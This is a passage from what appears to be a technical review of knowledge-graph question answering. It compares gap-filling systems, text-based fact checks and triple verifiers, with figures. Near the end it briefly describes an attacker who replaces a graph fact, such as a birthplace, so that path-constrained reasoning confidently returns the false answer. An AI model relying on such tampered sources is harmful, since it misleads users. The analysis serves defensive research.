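The researchers compared TGComplete with GoG and with a version of GoG that applies the same check to facts from the model's memory. They deleted 40% of the needed triples and used 300 questions per benchmark. A separate model judged whether a passage supported each added fact.

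| System and benchmark | Facts added | Facts rejected | Added facts with support (%) | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoG, CWQ | 507 | 0 | 2.3 | 39.3 |
| GoG with the check, CWQ | 54 | 453 | 11.1 | 38.7 |
| TGComplete, CWQ | 155 | 261 | 16.8 | 38.3 |
| GoG, WebQSP | 370 | 0 | 3.5 | 64.0 |
| GoG with the check, WebQSP | 85 | 285 | 3.5 | 62.0 |
| TGComplete, WebQSP | 257 | 232 | 11.7 | 68.3 |

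On CWQ, rejecting 453 of the 507 facts GoG added lowered its score by two questions in 300. Most of the additions had not contributed to the answers. Of GoG's correct CWQ answers, 66% could be reached from the graph's own triples and 3% needed an unsupported addition. For the other 31%, the model gave an answer that neither the graph nor the additions led to.

None of the differences in exact match between TGComplete and GoG was statistically significant, but with 300 questions, the CWQ data are compatible with a loss of almost 6 points. TGComplete also took about 1.6 times as long per question.

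Many of the facts TGComplete rejected were correct (24% on CWQ and 50% on WebQSP). The researchers had deleted the facts themselves, so they could compare whether an added fact was true with whether a passage supported it. Between 76% and 96% of the correct additions had no supporting passage, even after a search of all 6,040 articles in the collection. Among GoG's additions on CWQ, a first search found support for about 4% of the correct facts and about 4% of the incorrect ones, so the search did not help tell them apart.

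This result is partly due to the strict test, which required a single passage to name both entities and state the relation. Several passages together, or a larger collection, might support more of the facts. Freebase's intermediate entities also have no names that could appear in an article. Still, the experiment shows that a text check can reject many true graph facts even when it is correct about the text.

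Other methods try to keep more of the original text in the source. *How to Mitigate Information Loss in Knowledge Graphs for GraphRAG* (Huang, Bu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that restores the passages behind a graph's triples and adds missing facts needed to answer a question. Its exact match score was 29.1% higher than those of competing systems, but this figure is for the whole method, so it does not show how much of the gain came from filling gaps.

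When evidence is missing, some systems decline to answer, while others, such as BAR, fall back on a prediction without citations. Both approaches avoid presenting an unsupported path as grounded, but every refusal lowers the share of questions answered.

A statistical guarantee like that of Conformal Path Reasoning cannot recover the lost coverage either. With 90% of facts present, the coverage formula predicts that 27% of three-hop questions have no path to a correct answer. If so, selecting among the existing paths can include a correct answer for at most 73% of the questions.

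### False facts that pass a lookup

A false triple is harder to notice than a missing one because it does not stop the search. If 5% of a graph's triples are false and the errors are independent, a three-hop path has a 14% chance of containing at least one false triple. Such a path still has a validity ratio of 100%. The triple naming Peru's president in the 2015 graph is false because it is outdated, and better reasoning from the same graph would not correct it.

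False facts often enter a knowledge graph during its construction. *Less is More* (2025) notes that a source document may be wrong and that a model can make mistakes when it extracts triples. Its method has a model score the reliability of each triple and removes triples that score below a threshold. The scoring model sees only the triple, so it presumably relies on memory and could remove a true but surprising fact or keep a plausible error.

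*Schema-Aware Planning with Hybrid Knowledge Toolset for Knowledge Graph Triple Verification* (Ma, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes SHARP, a system that checks triples against more evidence. SHARP can look up definitions, neighboring facts and short paths in the graph, and search Wikipedia and the web. The researchers tested it on equal numbers of true and false triples, making the false ones by swapping one entity for another of the same type. Average accuracy was 87.1% on triples from Freebase and 93.6% on triples from Wikidata.

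On Wikidata, SHARP accepted 89.1% of the true triples, which implies that it caught about 98% of the false ones. If 50 of 1,000 triples were false, a checker with these rates would remove about 49 of them and 104 true ones. Nearly all the remaining triples would be true, but if the removals were independent, only 71% of the three-hop paths made of true facts would survive. Cleaning a graph can therefore cause more true claims to be rejected later. Outdated facts may be harder to catch than random swaps, because old documents still support them.

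An attacker can also tamper with the graph. If the attacker adds Tampa as a second birthplace for JaMarcus Russell, a rule that allows only one birthplace can reveal the conflict, but not which entry is false. If the attacker instead replaces the correct birthplace, Mobile, with Tampa, there is no conflict to detect. GCR would then permit the path to Tampa and block the path to Mobile, while still meeting its guarantee that every path is in the graph.

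When a fact in the source has been changed, a model that writes freely might still give the right answer from memory. *Measuring Contextual Adherence in LLM-based Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (Dell'Oro, 2026) studies this conflict between memory and evidence by giving models graphs with changes that range from slight to comical. Relying on memory is useful when the graph has been tampered with, but it is a fault when the graph is right and the model's memory is out of date. A hard constraint to follow the graph prevents the model from relying on memory in both cases.

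Comparing several sources offers some protection if they are independent. TGComplete counts different Wikipedia articles as separate sources without checking whether one copied from another, so one error repeated in several articles could look like agreement.
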